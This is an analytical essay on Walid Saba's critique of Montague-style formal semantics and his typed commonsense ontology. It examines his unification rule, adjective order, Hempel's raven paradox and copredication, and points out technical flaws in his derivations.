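# Walid Saba's critique of formal semantics and his proposal for a commonsense ontology

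## What Saba says formal semantics left out

Formal semanticists study meaning by translating sentences into logical formulas and computing the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Walid Saba, a computer scientist, has argued since the 2000s that the field went wrong by treating kinds of thing (person, cat, book) and properties of things (articulate, black, old) as the same sort of predicate. He proposes treating kinds as types in an ontology of commonsense, a hierarchy of the things people talk about, and properties as predicates that make sense only when applied to things of certain types. He holds that logic can then recover much of what speakers leave unsaid.

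Saba earned his doctorate at Carleton University in 1999 and taught at the University of Windsor and the American University of Beirut. He later worked at the American Institutes for Research, the firms Astound.ai and Ontologik.ai, and Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. His papers on the subject run from *Language, logic and ontology* (2006) to *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), and the later ones often repeat the earlier ones nearly word for word.

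### Montague's method on one sentence

The approach Saba wants to correct goes back to the logician Richard Montague (1930–1971). In *Universal Grammar* (1970), Montague saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. His method rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a compound expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how syntax combines them.

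Take "Felix is a black cat", in a simplified treatment. There are two basic types, e for entities and t for truth values. "Felix" denotes an entity. "Cat" and "black" each denote a function from entities to truth values, which returns true for some entities and false for the rest. Lambda notation is a way of writing such functions: λx.CAT(x) takes any x and returns true if x is a cat. The translation then goes step by step:

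- black ⇒ λx.BLACK(x)
- cat ⇒ λx.CAT(x)
- black cat ⇒ λx.(BLACK(x) ∧ CAT(x))
- Felix is a black cat ⇒ BLACK(felix) ∧ CAT(felix)

The last step replaces x with felix. "Felix is a cat" then follows, since a conjunction is true only if both halves are. Montague's full system also has possible worlds and times, and treats even a name as a set of properties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011). But the simple version already shows what bothers Saba. The noun and the adjective are treated the same way, and there is only one type for things. Cats, tables and Tuesdays are all of type e, so ARTICULATE(table) is as well formed as ARTICULATE(julie). Saba divides e into more specific types.

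### The argument from Julie

Saba (2018), in *Logical Semantics and Commonsense Knowledge*, makes his case with two sentences, "Julie is an articulate person" and "Julie is articulate". Their standard translations are:

- PERSON(julie) ∧ ARTICULATE(julie)
- ARTICULATE(julie)

The two sentences have more or less the same content, he argues, so the formulas should be true in more or less the same circumstances. That requires Julie to be a person already, before anyone judges whether she is articulate. The conjunction cannot express this "already", because a ∧ b is equivalent to b ∧ a. Saba concludes that PERSON is no second assertion alongside ARTICULATE. It is something that ARTICULATE presupposes, and it belongs in the type of the variable. Both sentences then get one translation:

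(∃julie :: person)(ARTICULATE(julie))

The double colon assigns a type, so the formula means that there is an object named julie, of type person, of which ARTICULATE is true. Saba (2020) makes the same point in *Language and its Commonsense* by saying that we must judge that Julie is a human before we judge that she is articulate, whereas standard logic evaluates the two judgments in parallel.

Saba keeps the rest of Montague's system. The standard translation of "an adorable cat" is λP[(∃x)(CAT(x) ∧ ADORABLE(x) ∧ P(x))], where P stands for whatever the rest of the sentence adds. Saba writes λP[(∃x :: cat)(ADORABLE(x) ∧ P(x))], which makes "cat" the type of the variable instead of a predicate. Other nouns, such as "thief" and "teacher", remain predicates because in his view what exists is a human, who may steal or teach for a time. To tell the two groups apart, he uses a test from the philosopher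 Fred Sommers, based on what people can say of a thing truly or falsely but not absurdly.

### What a meaning postulate can do

The equivalence of the two Julie sentences supports less than Saba draws from it. PERSON(julie) ∧ ARTICULATE(julie) is equivalent to ARTICULATE(julie) exactly when the second implies PERSON(julie). That is ordinary entailment, and formal semantics has had a device for it since 1952, when Rudolf Carnap introduced meaning postulates. These are stipulations about how the extensions of words relate. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, is that whoever is a bachelor is not married. Montague used many such postulates himself. For Julie one is enough:

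∀x(ARTICULATE(x) → PERSON(x))

With this in place, the two standard translations are true in exactly the same models, without any types and regardless of the order of the conjuncts. Logicians also routinely turn typed quantifiers into untyped ones by making the type a predicate. This turns (∃x :: person)(ARTICULATE(x)) into ∃x(PERSON(x) ∧ ARTICULATE(x)), the form Saba set out to replace. So if his types add something, it has to show up in sentences that the typed logic rules out but the untyped logic allows.

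Given the postulate that only persons are articulate, "The table is not articulate" is true, because no table is a person. Saba holds that nobody can sensibly apply ARTICULATE to a table, so both this sentence and "The table is articulate" are absurd. In 2020 he listed the oddity of "articulate table" among the things a four-year-old knows.

Negation also supports Saba's point about Julie. Someone who hears "Julie is not articulate" still takes Julie to be a person. The postulate does not explain why, since ¬ARTICULATE(julie) is also true if Julie is a sailing boat. Surviving negation is the usual sign of a presupposition, so Saba seems to be right that Julie's personhood is background to the sentence and not part of what it asserts.

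It is less clear whether logic needs his types to capture that. Philosophers discuss such sentences as category mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, some hold that they have content but no truth value, and others that they suffer from a failed presupposition, as "The king of France is bald" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* cites Nicholas Asher (2011) and Ofra Magidor (2013) for detailed defences of the presuppositional approach. Asher's version is close to Saba's view, since it ties the presupposition to the thing's type, which the lexicon supplies. Magidor instead ties it to what the people in a conversation take for granted about the thing, and holds that a sentence that violates it is still meaningful and either true or false. On her account, "The table is not articulate" can be true but inappropriate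 to say, and the semanticist can keep the postulate and add a presupposition to it.

Ordinary usage gives her some support. "Of course the table isn't articulate, it's a table" is a natural thing to tell a child who has been talking to one, and it sounds true. "The table is not articulate" isn't clearly absurd in Saba's own system either. When two types clash, his unification rule can link them by a relation, which is how he interprets "The corner table wants another beer" as being about the person sitting at the table. The same rule could make "The table is not articulate" a remark about the people sitting there.

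### The missing text

Julie's personhood is a mild case of what Saba calls the missing text: whatever speakers leave out because hearers can supply it. Saba (2008), in *Commonsense Knowledge, Ontology and Ordinary Language*, already put "Sheba is articulate", understood as "Sheba is [an] articulate [person]", on a list with much less obvious omissions. These examples come from his 2018 and 2020 lists:

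| Sentence | What the hearer supplies | Usual name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The corner table wants another beer | [the person sitting at] the corner table | Metonymy |
| Jon bought a brick house | a brick[-made] house | Nominal compounds |
| Carlos likes to play bridge | [the game] bridge | Lexical ambiguity |
| BBC has a reporter in every country | a [different] reporter | Quantifier scope |
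| Jon had pizza with pineapple / with his kids | [topped] with / [together] with | Prepositional attachment |

Saba explains these omissions as a way of saving effort. Speakers put as little as they can into words and trust hearers to infer the rest, and over time this practice has settled where their combined effort is lowest. Since everyone tends to leave out the same things, the knowledge that fills the gaps must be shared. Saba objects that linguists have studied these phenomena separately, with proposals that do not fit together, even though they all have one cause. In 2008 he located that cause in logics "devoid of any ontological content".

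The rows are not equally good evidence for this. Montague did account for quantifier scope. He gave "Every man loves a woman" two derivations, one for each reading, and the same treatment yields both readings of the BBC sentence without assuming a missing word. His grammar does not determine which reading is intended. That seems to depend more on facts, such as how many countries one reporter can cover, than on what type of thing a reporter is. Saba's informal explanation of "Jon visited a house on every street" in 2008 also relied on such a fact, that in the world we live in a house cannot be on more than one street.

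Hearers also do not always fill the gap in the same way. In 2006 Saba himself cited experiments by Kurtzman and MacDonald (1993) which suggested that people differ in their scope preferences in the same context. The opening lists of the 2018 and 2020 papers include both nominal compounds and scope, but in the conclusions Saba sets both aside as needing an extension of his formalism. His claim of a common cause therefore goes well beyond the cases he works out in those papers.

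### Hobbs's remark

The idea that one remedy might solve all these problems comes from a remark by the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs, which Saba returns to in paper after paper. In *Ontological Promiscuity* (1985), Hobbs described semantics as the attempt to specify the relation between language and the world. He said semantics would become "nearly trivial" if one could assume a theory of the world with the same structure as the way people talk about it. Hobbs saw two options, a "correct" theory that would have to include quantum physics and all the other sciences, and a promiscuous theory that admits whatever people talk about. Saba takes the second. *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023) and *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) turn the remark into a proposal to reverse-engineer language to discover how people use it to talk about the world. This goes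 further than Hobbs's remark, which concerns what would follow if such a theory were already available.

Read as a conditional, Saba's claim also mostly moves the difficulty into the ontology rather than removing it. If the ontology already records that people sit at tables and drink beer, the step from the corner table to the customer is short, but somebody had to put those facts there. Saba accepts this, and in 2020 named discovering the ontology as the main work remaining.

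Montague was also nearer to Hobbs than Saba's criticism suggests. His models are meant to specify what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "reality as conceived by language", rather than physical reality. For instance, every part of water counts as water, even if chemists disagree. But Montague did not settle on one such model. In his framework, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model in which A is true, so the definition covers a whole class of models and leaves their contents largely open. Saba wants the contents filled in. Following the philosopher Nino Cocchiarella, he contrasts logic as a calculus, which has no content of its own, with logic as a language, which does.

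### Was word meaning ever the task?

Many formal semanticists would reply that they left word meanings open on purpose. Richmond Thomason, who edited Montague's papers, argued in 1974 that semantics has different aims from lexicography. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the inference from "Kim is pregnant" to "Kim is not a man", which rests on a generalization of biology rather than logic. On this view, a theory of how sentence meanings arise from word meanings need not specify how any two nouns differ or explain the link between "articulate" and "person". Saba's ontology might not be a rival to Montague's framework, since type-logical theories can be combined with many competing hypotheses about lexical meaning, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011).

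This defence has weakened since 1974, partly because semanticists in Montague's own tradition brought parts of word meaning back into the theory, as David Dowty did in 1979 and Gennaro Chierchia and Sally McConnell-Ginet did in 2000. Thomason himself thought, in *Knowledge representation and knowledge of words* (1991), that the shortcomings of the logical approach were probably clearest in word meaning. A postulate for "see" can license the step from "Bill saw someone kiss Margaret" to "someone kissed Margaret", but the same condition holds of "hear", "learn", "remember" and "prove", so it falls far short of giving the meaning of "see". Linguists, he wrote, had built a successful science by "systematically ignoring" the cases where knowledge of language interacts strongly with knowledge of the world. Saba made very nearly the same complaint fifteen years later, in the 2006 paper.

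Thomason's example is also a problem for Saba. ARTICULATE(x :: human) specifies that the word applies to humans, but it does not distinguish "articulate" from "thief" or any other predicate that people say of humans. Thomason also asked for a logic of conclusions that normally hold but admit exceptions, such as the step from "Alice used the match to light a fire" to "Alice struck the match". Types are poorly suited to such conclusions because a type either admits a thing or excludes it. Saba wrote in 2006 that hearers must treat such inferences as open to retraction, but his typed translation of the Julie sentences does not provide for retraction.

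### From repairing Montague to rejecting his starting point

Saba's attitude to Montague has changed. In 2008 he wanted to enrich logical semantics with an ontology, and in 2018 he traced the troubles of logical semantics to one oversight. In 2020 he still proposed to embed his types in "the standard Montague (1974) representation". He derived "All ravens are black" word by word with lambda terms, much as Montague would have done, except that the quantifier first ranges over things and then narrows to ravens.

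Four years later, in 2024, Saba took a different tone. He grouped Montague with Noam Chomsky, who assumed an innate universal grammar, and George Lakoff, who derived linguistic competence from idealized cognitive models. He wrote that all three inspired decades of unsuccessful top-down work through theories that made "questionable assumptions". Montague's was that the tools of formal logic can describe natural language.

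In 2018 Saba called data-driven approaches to language "totally misguided". Large language models then arrived, and by August 2023, in *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, Saba (2023) credited them with unprecedented progress. He attributed this progress to their working bottom-up from usage, but still denied that they explain how language works.

The new verdict on Montague is hard to reconcile with the older papers, because (∃julie :: person)(ARTICULATE(julie)) is itself a formula of formal logic. If it is questionable whether logic can describe natural language, it is also questionable whether Saba's translations can. Saba probably objects to Montague's starting point, a logic fixed in advance, and not to logical notation itself. That would fit with the 2006 paper, where Saba already insisted that researchers must discover the structure of commonsense knowledge in how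 people use words, not invent it.

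## How the type system works

Saba gets his types by asking what each word can sensibly apply to. Four of the sample predicates that Saba introduced in 2008 and kept in later papers are properties:

- OLD(x :: entity)
- HEAVY(x :: physical)
- HUNGRY(x :: living)
- ARTICULATE(x :: human)

Together they imply a small hierarchy, human ⊑ living ⊑ physical ⊑ entity, where ⊑ means "is a subtype of". People can say of a subtype anything they can say of the types above it, so a human can be old, heavy, hungry or articulate, but a stone can only be old or heavy. The other samples are relations, such as RIDE(x :: human, y :: vehicle) and DRIVE(x :: human, y :: car), which add a branch from physical things down to vehicles and cars. At the very top is thing, the type Saba gives to the bearer of a name before he knows anything else about it.

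The 2008 paper's formal definition of a subtype reverses the subset relation. Under that definition, s is a subtype of t if the predicates that apply to s are a subset of those that apply to t. But every predicate that applies to entities in general also applies to humans, and humans have further predicates of their own, so the predicates that apply to t should be a subset of those that apply to s. Saba's examples all assume this corrected version.

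### The unification rule

A variable often picks up several types in one sentence, one from its noun and others from the predicates that apply to it. Type unification, written s • t, reconciles them. Saba (2007), in *Ontology and Formal Semantics (Integration Overdue)*, defined it by four cases, which the 2008 paper repeats. For a quantifier Q, either ∀ or ∃, the formula (Qx :: (s • t))(P(x)) becomes:

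1. (Qx :: s)(P(x)), if s ⊑ t
2. (Qx :: t)(P(x)), if t ⊑ s
3. (Qx :: s)(Qy :: t)(R(x, y) ∧ P(y)), if neither type is a subtype of the other but there is a most salient relation R between them
4. ⊥, a failure, otherwise

In the first two cases, the result is the narrower type. The third case keeps both objects, links them by R and applies the predicate to the second. If s is table and t is human, R is "sitting at", and the human wants the beer. The 2018 and 2020 papers use the same variable for both objects, which would make one thing both a table and a human, so the older version is better.

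Even that version gives the wrong meaning for sentences with "every". "Every table wants a beer" would mean that every human sits at every table and wants a beer. Either the second quantifier should be "some" or R should go into an if-clause. Saba uses an if-clause when he interprets "Exercising is wise" as "any human who is the agent of an exercising activity is wise", although his stated rule does not allow it.

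"Sara owns a black cat" needs only the first two cases. Saba assumes BLACK(x :: physical) and OWN(x :: human, y :: entity), and writes ∃¹ for "there is exactly one". The first translation collects all the types:

(∃¹Sara :: thing)(∃c :: cat)(BLACK(c :: physical) ∧ OWN(Sara :: human, c :: entity))

Sara is a thing because she has a name and a human because she owns something. Since human ⊑ thing, thing • human gives human. The cat has three types, which unify in two steps:

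- (physical • entity) • cat → physical • cat
- physical • cat → cat

The result is (∃¹Sara :: human)(∃c :: cat)(BLACK(c) ∧ OWN(Sara, c)). Sara's type, human, comes from OWN and isn't stated in the sentence, so the result is only as good as the type assignments. Museums own things too, but with this entry for OWN, "The museum owns a black cat" would trigger the third case and be interpreted as saying that a person connected with the museum owns the cat.

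In the 2007 paper, Saba also uses unification to track whether a thing exists. A superscript marks objects that need not exist, as in PLAN(x :: human, y :: eventᵃ). If any predicate requires a real object, the superscript disappears, so eventᵃ • event gives event. "Jon painted a dog" therefore doesn't imply that the dog exists, but "Jon painted his own dog" does, because people can only own real dogs. The 2008 paper gets the same results with an explicit predicate for existence. Saba offers this as a simpler alternative to Montague's special treatment of verbs like "seek", which prevents "Jon sought a unicorn" from implying that unicorns exist. By the same reasoning, "Jon planned the trip" doesn't imply that the trip took place. But Saba restricts LENGTHY to existing events and concludes that the trip in "Jon planned the lengthy trip" is real. That seems wrong, since Jon can plan a lengthy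 trip and then cancel it.

### Why teachers are not a type

"Teacher", "thief" and "dancer" are predicates in this system. Saba defines a teacher as a human who is the agent of some teaching:

(∀x :: human)(TEACHER(x) ≡ (∃a :: activity)(TEACHING(a) ∧ AGENT(a, x)))

Under the matching definition of "dancer", anyone who has danced once at a wedding is a dancer. Saba called this definition simplistic in 2020. The definition of such a noun can also change with what a community counts as a teacher or a thief. Keeping these nouns out of the hierarchy lets it remain a tree in which every type has a single parent. If teacher and thief were both types, a type for thieving teachers would need both as parents. Saba suspects that so many AI ontologies are full of types with several parents because they treat such predicates as types.

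Zhaohui Luo, whose semantics builds on the type theory of the logician Per Martin-Löf, instead treats common nouns in general as types. *A type theoretical framework for natural language semantics* (2013) describes this as a possible compromise between only a handful of types and letting every formula define one. Having only a handful makes it hard to express which nouns a verb or adjective can go with.

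Luo treats common nouns as types. Saba accepts this for "man" and "bank" but objects that it fails for nouns that name a role, such as "teacher". "John is an excellent teacher" does not imply that John is excellent. The adjective describes his teaching, and if "teacher" is a type, the meaning of the sentence includes no teaching for the adjective to describe.

The inference alone does not decide the matter. Luo's system has dependent types, which can vary with another argument, so "excellent" could take the noun as an argument. Being excellent as a teacher and being excellent as a human would then be different properties, and John could have one without the other. Saba gave better evidence in 2008 with a pair of sentences: "Olga is an old dancer. She has been doing that for 30 years." Here "that" refers to dancing, so the meaning of "dancer" has to make an activity available. But a theory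 could still have a type dancer if it linked each dancer to some dancing.

### Beautiful, experienced and recreational dancers

"Olga is a beautiful dancer" can mean that Olga is beautiful or that she dances beautifully. One traditional account gives "beautiful" two meanings. The linguist Richard Larson proposed in the 1990s that the ambiguity comes from the noun, since "dancer" introduces both a person and an activity for the adjective to describe. Saba adopts this idea and adds types to determine which readings survive. BEAUTIFUL applies to any entity, and both humans and dancings are entities, so both halves of the disjunction remain:

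(∃¹Olga :: human)(∃a :: dancing)(AGENT(a, Olga) ∧ (BEAUTIFUL(Olga) ∨ BEAUTIFUL(a)))

In "Olga is an experienced dancer", "experienced" applies only to humans. The half about the activity requires dancing • human, which fails, so only EXPERIENCED(Olga) is left. "Recreational" applies only to activities, so in "Olga is a recreational dancer" the half about Olga fails instead. This explains why only one of the three sentences is ambiguous.

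However, a disjunction represents ambiguity poorly because its negation denies both halves. "Olga is not a beautiful dancer" would always mean that neither Olga nor her dancing is beautiful, when it usually means only that her dancing is not.

The rule also has trouble explaining the failures. Humans and dancings are not subtypes of each other, but they do have a salient relation, because humans are the agents of dancings. The third case of the rule should therefore pass "experienced" from the dancing to the dancer instead of letting it fail. Saba noticed this and added the proviso that hearers look for a salient relation only when everything else "locally" fails. Since EXPERIENCED(Olga) already works, hearers don't need to look for one.

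With the proviso, though, the rule no longer determines what two types unify to, because the result depends on what else is in the sentence. In the 2008 paper, activity • human fails in "Olga is an elderly teacher" but yields the relation of agency in "Exercising is wise". Saba does not define how much of the sentence counts as local.

The proviso also matters for ambiguous nouns. In "Jon cancelled the party", Saba starts with two types for "party", political group and recreational event. "Cancelled" requires an event, which rules out the political group. Without the proviso, the sentence could also mean that Jon cancelled an event organised by a political party. In "Jon promoted the party", both types correctly remain.

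### Adjective order

English speakers prefer "a beautiful red car" to "a red beautiful car". Saba explains this with a rule from programming languages about casting, which means treating an object of one type as an object of another. A program can always treat a car as an entity by ignoring some of what it knows, but it cannot treat any given entity as a car, because it would have to add information that it does not have. The two orders correspond to:

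- BEAUTIFUL(RED(x :: physical) :: entity)
- RED(BEAUTIFUL(x :: entity) :: physical)

The first casts up from physical to entity, which is allowed, and the second casts down, which is not. In general, the adjective nearer the noun must have the same type as the other adjective or a subtype of that type.

The idea also predicts that adjective order can affect meaning. In "Olga is a beautiful young dancer", "young" applies first, and only to physical things, so "beautiful" can then describe Olga but not her dancing. That seems right, since the phrase is naturally about Olga's looks. In "Olga is a young and beautiful dancer", the two adjectives can apply separately, so "beautiful" can also describe her dancing.

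But the ban on casting down is hard to reconcile with the rest of the system. The unification rule routinely replaces a general type with a narrower one, as when Sara's type changed from thing to human. *No Adjective Ordering Mystery, and No Raven Paradox, Just an Ontological Mishap* (2019) says that entity • (physical • car) succeeds and that physical • (entity • car) is not allowed, but under Saba's own rule both come out as car. He had already pointed out in *A Note on Ontology and Ordinary Language* (2007) that unification is commutative and associative, so order and grouping don't affect the result.

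In the 2008 paper, Saba is more careful. He says that both unifications succeed and that casting is a separate check that comes first. This removes the contradiction, but the check then needs its own justification. Everywhere else, RED(x) is true or false, and it makes no sense to call a truth value beautiful. For the nesting to work, RED has to return an object. If it returns the car, the next adjective applies to a car and no downward cast is needed.

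The rule also leaves many pairs of adjectives unordered, because it allows either order when both adjectives apply to the same type. HEAVY and RED both apply to physical things, so "heavy red box" and "red heavy box" should sound equally good. The same is true of "big" and "red" if BIG applies to physical things. Saba could assign BIG to entities, since people also speak of big ideas, but then the rule could not order "big" and "beautiful".

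For some pairs of adjectives, Saba's type assignments favour the order that English speakers avoid. HUNGRY applies to living things and BLACK to physical things, and living ⊑ physical. "Hungry black cat" therefore requires a cast down from physical to living, while "black hungry cat" does not.

In 2018 Saba suggested that the ontology might be partly innate if types explain adjective order across languages, and he cited a psycholinguistic study in support. That study, *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences* (Scontras, Degen and Goodman, 2017), instead explains the order by subjectivity, with less subjective adjectives standing closer to the noun. People agree more readily on whether a box is blue than on whether it is big, so English speakers say "big blue box". The researchers had 45 English speakers choose between phrases such as "the red small chair" and "the small red chair",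 and 28 people rate how subjective each of 26 adjectives was. Subjectivity accounted for 85% of the variation in preferences. In a second experiment with 78 adjectives it accounted for 51%, or 61% without superlatives such as "best", which come first whatever their meaning. Scontras and colleagues attribute the pattern to general properties of cognition and do not mention a hierarchy of types as the cause. *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* later proposed that the pattern arises because the adjective nearer the noun often combines with it first and speakers need hearers to identify the right object.

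Later work treats subjectivity as one factor among several. *Subjectivity predicts adjective ordering preferences in Hebrew, but lexical factors matter too* (2023) suggests that word frequency may also play a part. In *Evaluating a Century of Progress on the Cognitive Science of Adjective Ordering*, Dyer, Torres and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors on 32 languages and found that a considerable gap remains even when they are combined. One of the eight, which dates back to at least 1960, is close to Saba's idea. It predicts that adjectives that go with a wider range of nouns stand farther from the noun. Because this is a statistical tendency, it allows exceptions such as "hungry black cat", a phrase that refutes any type rule that blocks it.

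Adjective order across languages is at least compatible with Saba's account. *Predicting cross-linguistic adjective order with information gain* (2020) reports that Mandarin speakers prefer the English order and Arabic speakers its mirror image, "the box blue big", which keeps the same adjective next to the noun. The case for innateness is weaker. *Universal linguistic hierarchies are not innately wired. Evidence from multiple adjectives* reports experiments in which people took no longer to process the supposedly wrong orders, and it found no evidence of an innate hierarchy that imposes a single order.

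### Hempel's ravens

Saba also claims to dissolve a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. It concerns two hypotheses:

- H1: All ravens are black.
- H2: All non-black things are not ravens.

The hypotheses "All ravens are black" (H1) and "All non-black things are non-ravens" (H2) are logically equivalent. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so it seems to confirm H2. Whatever confirms a hypothesis should also confirm an equivalent one, so the shoe also confirms that all ravens are black.

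Bayesians, who measure confirmation by changes in probability, often accept this and add that the shoe confirms H1 only very slightly. Saba replies that the shoe would then also confirm "All ravens are green", and that one observation cannot confirm two incompatible hypotheses. But one observation can raise the probability of both, as when learning that a die landed on an even number raises the probability of a two and of a four, each from 1/6 to 1/3.

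Saba's own solution is that H1 and H2 have the same logical form, (∀x :: raven)(BLACK(x)), which only ravens can confirm or refute. He translates "ravens" as the type judgment (x :: raven), which is simply true once x ranges over ravens. H1 then goes as follows, with ⊃ for "if … then":

- (∀x :: thing)((x :: raven) ⊃ BLACK(x :: physical))
- (∀x :: raven)(true ⊃ BLACK(x))
- (∀x :: raven)(BLACK(x))

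For H2, the quantifier narrows first to physical things, because of BLACK, and then to ravens:

- (∀x :: thing)(¬BLACK(x :: physical) ⊃ ¬(x :: raven))
- (∀x :: physical)(¬BLACK(x) ⊃ ¬(x :: raven))
- (∀x :: raven)(¬BLACK(x) ⊃ ¬true)
- (∀x :: raven)(BLACK(x))

The third line is the suspicious one. H2 says of certain things that they are *not* ravens, and Saba uses this to restrict x to ravens. The same steps, with the usual translation of "some", have a strange effect on "Some physical things are not ravens":

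- (∃x :: physical)(¬(x :: raven))
- (∃x :: raven)(¬true)
- false

Any shoe shows that the sentence is true. The same method also makes "All physical things are ravens" true, since the sentence becomes (∀x :: raven)(true).

Saba mistakenly treats "is a raven" like "is articulate". "Julie is not articulate" presupposes that Julie is a person, but "That is not a raven" does not presuppose that the thing is a raven. Saba could stop negated type judgments from narrowing the quantifier, but then H2 would stay at its second line, a statement about all physical things, and the white shoe would confirm it again.

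Hempel had already considered limiting a hypothesis to a "field of application", and he argued that the field for "All sodium salts burn yellow" cannot simply be the sodium salts, because chemists also use the hypothesis on unknown samples. If the flame isn't yellow, they conclude that the sample contains no sodium salt. In the same way, a birdwatcher who sees a white bird concludes "That is not a raven", but Saba's derivation would make that conclusion false.

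## Copredication, metonymy and nominal compounds

"Jon bought and studied *Das Kapital*" applies two verbs to one book, but in Saba's system "buy" requires a physical object and "study" requires information. Linguists call it copredication when one noun, in one context, takes predicates that seem to require different types of thing. "Book" is not ambiguous in the way "bank" is, because speakers routinely use "book" once for both the volume and the text, but can use "bank" once for both a riverside and a financial institution only as a pun.

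### Rival treatments

The linguist James Pustejovsky proposed in 1995 that such nouns have a dot type, which lists several aspects of one thing. "Book" has the type physical • information, and each verb selects the aspect it needs. Saba instead uses the dot to reconcile two types. Pustejovsky and Nicholas Asher later built a typed logic for this selection. Luo gets a similar result by coercion, which converts a book into a physical object or into information when a verb requires it.

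Asher later pointed out a problem with changing the type of the noun. In "Julie enjoyed a book. It was a mystery", Julie enjoyed an event, such as reading the book. But if "enjoyed" changes the type of "book" to event, "it" no longer has a book to refer to. In 2015 Asher therefore kept the noun's type unchanged and made the adjustment where the verb combines with the noun, by an operation he calls transformation.

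Saba agreed with the spirit of this in 2018, but found it unclear how the operation selects the activity of reading in "Julie enjoyed the book" and the book's content in "Julie criticized the book". He also objected that general types cannot separate the uses of "Barcelona", because the residents who voted for independence, the team that lost to Real Madrid and the council that announced a curfew are all groups of people.

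Saba objects to dot types mainly because nobody can list all the aspects of a thing in advance. In *Compositional Semantics Grounded in Commonsense Metaphysics*, Saba (2007) gives the example of "John painted a large elephant". John produced a painting, so "elephant" would need a pictorial aspect, and so would the noun for anything else people can paint.

The objection works better for elephants than for books. In *Copredication as Illusion*, the philosopher Collins (2023) suggests that "book" may have only three uses: for a volume, for a type of volume ("The book sold out in a week") and for a text. Saba also needs a list, of relations between types, but it could be much shorter because one entry for humans and food covers both omelets and ham sandwiches.

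### Two objects instead of two aspects

Saba treats the book and its content as separate objects. His 2018 derivation starts by collecting the types:

(∃¹Jon :: thing)(∃¹DasKapital :: book)(∃a₁ :: activity)(∃a₂ :: activity)(STUDYING(a₁) ∧ SUBJECT(a₁, Jon :: human) ∧ OBJECT(a₁, DasKapital :: content) ∧ BUYING(a₂) ∧ SUBJECT(a₂, Jon :: human) ∧ OBJECT(a₂, DasKapital :: physical))

Jon becomes human, as Sara did in "Sara owns a black cat". *Das Kapital* needs two unifications, one for each verb:

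- the thing bought: physical • book → book
- the thing studied: content • book → a book and a content, linked by HASCONTENT

Since neither book nor content is a subtype of the other, the rule adds a new object x. The result is:

(∃¹Jon :: human)(∃¹DasKapital :: book)(∃a₁ :: activity)(∃a₂ :: activity)(∃x :: content)(STUDYING(a₁) ∧ SUBJECT(a₁, Jon) ∧ OBJECT(a₁, x) ∧ BUYING(a₂) ∧ SUBJECT(a₂, Jon) ∧ OBJECT(a₂, DasKapital) ∧ HASCONTENT(DasKapital, x))

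In Saba's analysis, Jon bought the book and studied its content. An earlier draft handled "Jon owns Das Kapital but he does not agree with it" in the same way, taking "it" to refer to the book's content.

The result is sensible, but the unification rule does not quite produce it. As Saba states it, the rule transfers everything the sentence predicates of the original object to the new one. In his 2008 example, "Jon read a book and then he burned it", a literal application would mean that Jon burned the content. The rule has to apply separately to each mention of the book, so that only the verb with the type mismatch takes the new object.

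The formula also mishandles the name, because it makes *Das Kapital* a unique object of type book, and Saba holds that a book is ultimately a physical object. If Jon and Sara each bought *Das Kapital*, they would have bought the same volume. The name seems to refer to the text, in which case "bought" should introduce the extra object, a copy, and "studied" should need none. Collins adds that some books have no volume, such as one on a hard drive or one somebody has memorised.

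### The omelet and its eater

A waiter who says "The omelet wants a beer" is using metonymy, since he names the dish to refer to the customer. Saba begins with:

(∃¹oml :: omelet)(∃b :: beer)(∃a₁ :: activity)(WANTING(a₁) ∧ SUBJECT(a₁, oml :: human) ∧ OBJECT(a₁, b :: thing))

The beer is easy, because beer • thing gives beer. But omelet and human are not subtypes of each other. An omelet is food, and the most salient relation between humans and food is eating, so the rule adds a human x and an eating a₂:

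(∃¹oml :: omelet)(∃b :: beer)(∃a₁ :: activity)(∃a₂ :: activity)(∃x :: human)(EATING(a₂) ∧ SUBJECT(a₂, x) ∧ OBJECT(a₂, oml) ∧ WANTING(a₁) ∧ SUBJECT(a₁, x) ∧ OBJECT(a₁, b))

The omelet stands for the person eating it, who wants the beer. Saba derives the content of *Das Kapital* by the same step, so he concludes that copredication and metonymy are one phenomenon. In 2008 he was more cautious, calling copredication a special case of metonymy in which the possible relations are much more constrained.

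### What makes a relation salient

Both derivations depend on the function msr, which returns the most salient relation between two types. Saba defined it in 2008 to explain what happens after "Pass that car, will you." If the speaker continues "He is really annoying me", "he" is the driver. If the speaker continues "They are really annoying me", "they" are the people riding in the car. For types s and t, the procedure is:

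1. List the relations that hold between s and t themselves.
2. Move from t to its parent type, add the relations between s and that parent to the end of the list, and continue up the hierarchy.
3. Drop the relations that do not fit the number of people or things in question.
4. Take the first relation left on the list.

Starting from human and car, the procedure reaches DRIVE first, then RIDE at vehicle and MAKE at artifact. Only one person drives a car at a time, so "they" rules out DRIVE and leaves RIDE.

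For the omelet, the procedure moves up from omelet to food and finds EAT. But it favours relations lower in the hierarchy. People scramble eggs and hardly anything else, so SCRAMBLE belongs below EAT, and the procedure would interpret "The eggs want a beer" as being about the cook. In a restaurant kitchen, "The omelet is on his break" might well be about the cook, but the function cannot account for the setting because its only inputs are types and numbers.

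Saba also expects the function to supply reading in "Jon enjoyed the book". But his entry for READ relates humans to content, and content is not above book in the hierarchy, so the function cannot supply it. Even if READ were on the list, it would tie with WRITE. Saba leaves such ties for later work but suggests that the number of people involved could break them, since far more people read a book than write one. He then makes salience inversely proportional to this number, which would favour writing.

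### Three copies of one novel

Copredication is harder to analyze when it involves counting. The standard example is "picked up and mastered three books", which *dot-types and identity criteria* (2018) credits to Asher. In *Composing Criteria of Individuation*, the linguist Gotham (2014) considers two situations. In the first, Fred picks up three separate copies of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* and masters the novel. "Fred picked up three books" is then true, but "Fred mastered three books" and "Fred picked up and mastered three books" are false. In the second, a single volume contains three novels, and the combined sentence is also false. Gotham concludes that for the combined sentence to be true, the three books must differ both as volumes and as texts.

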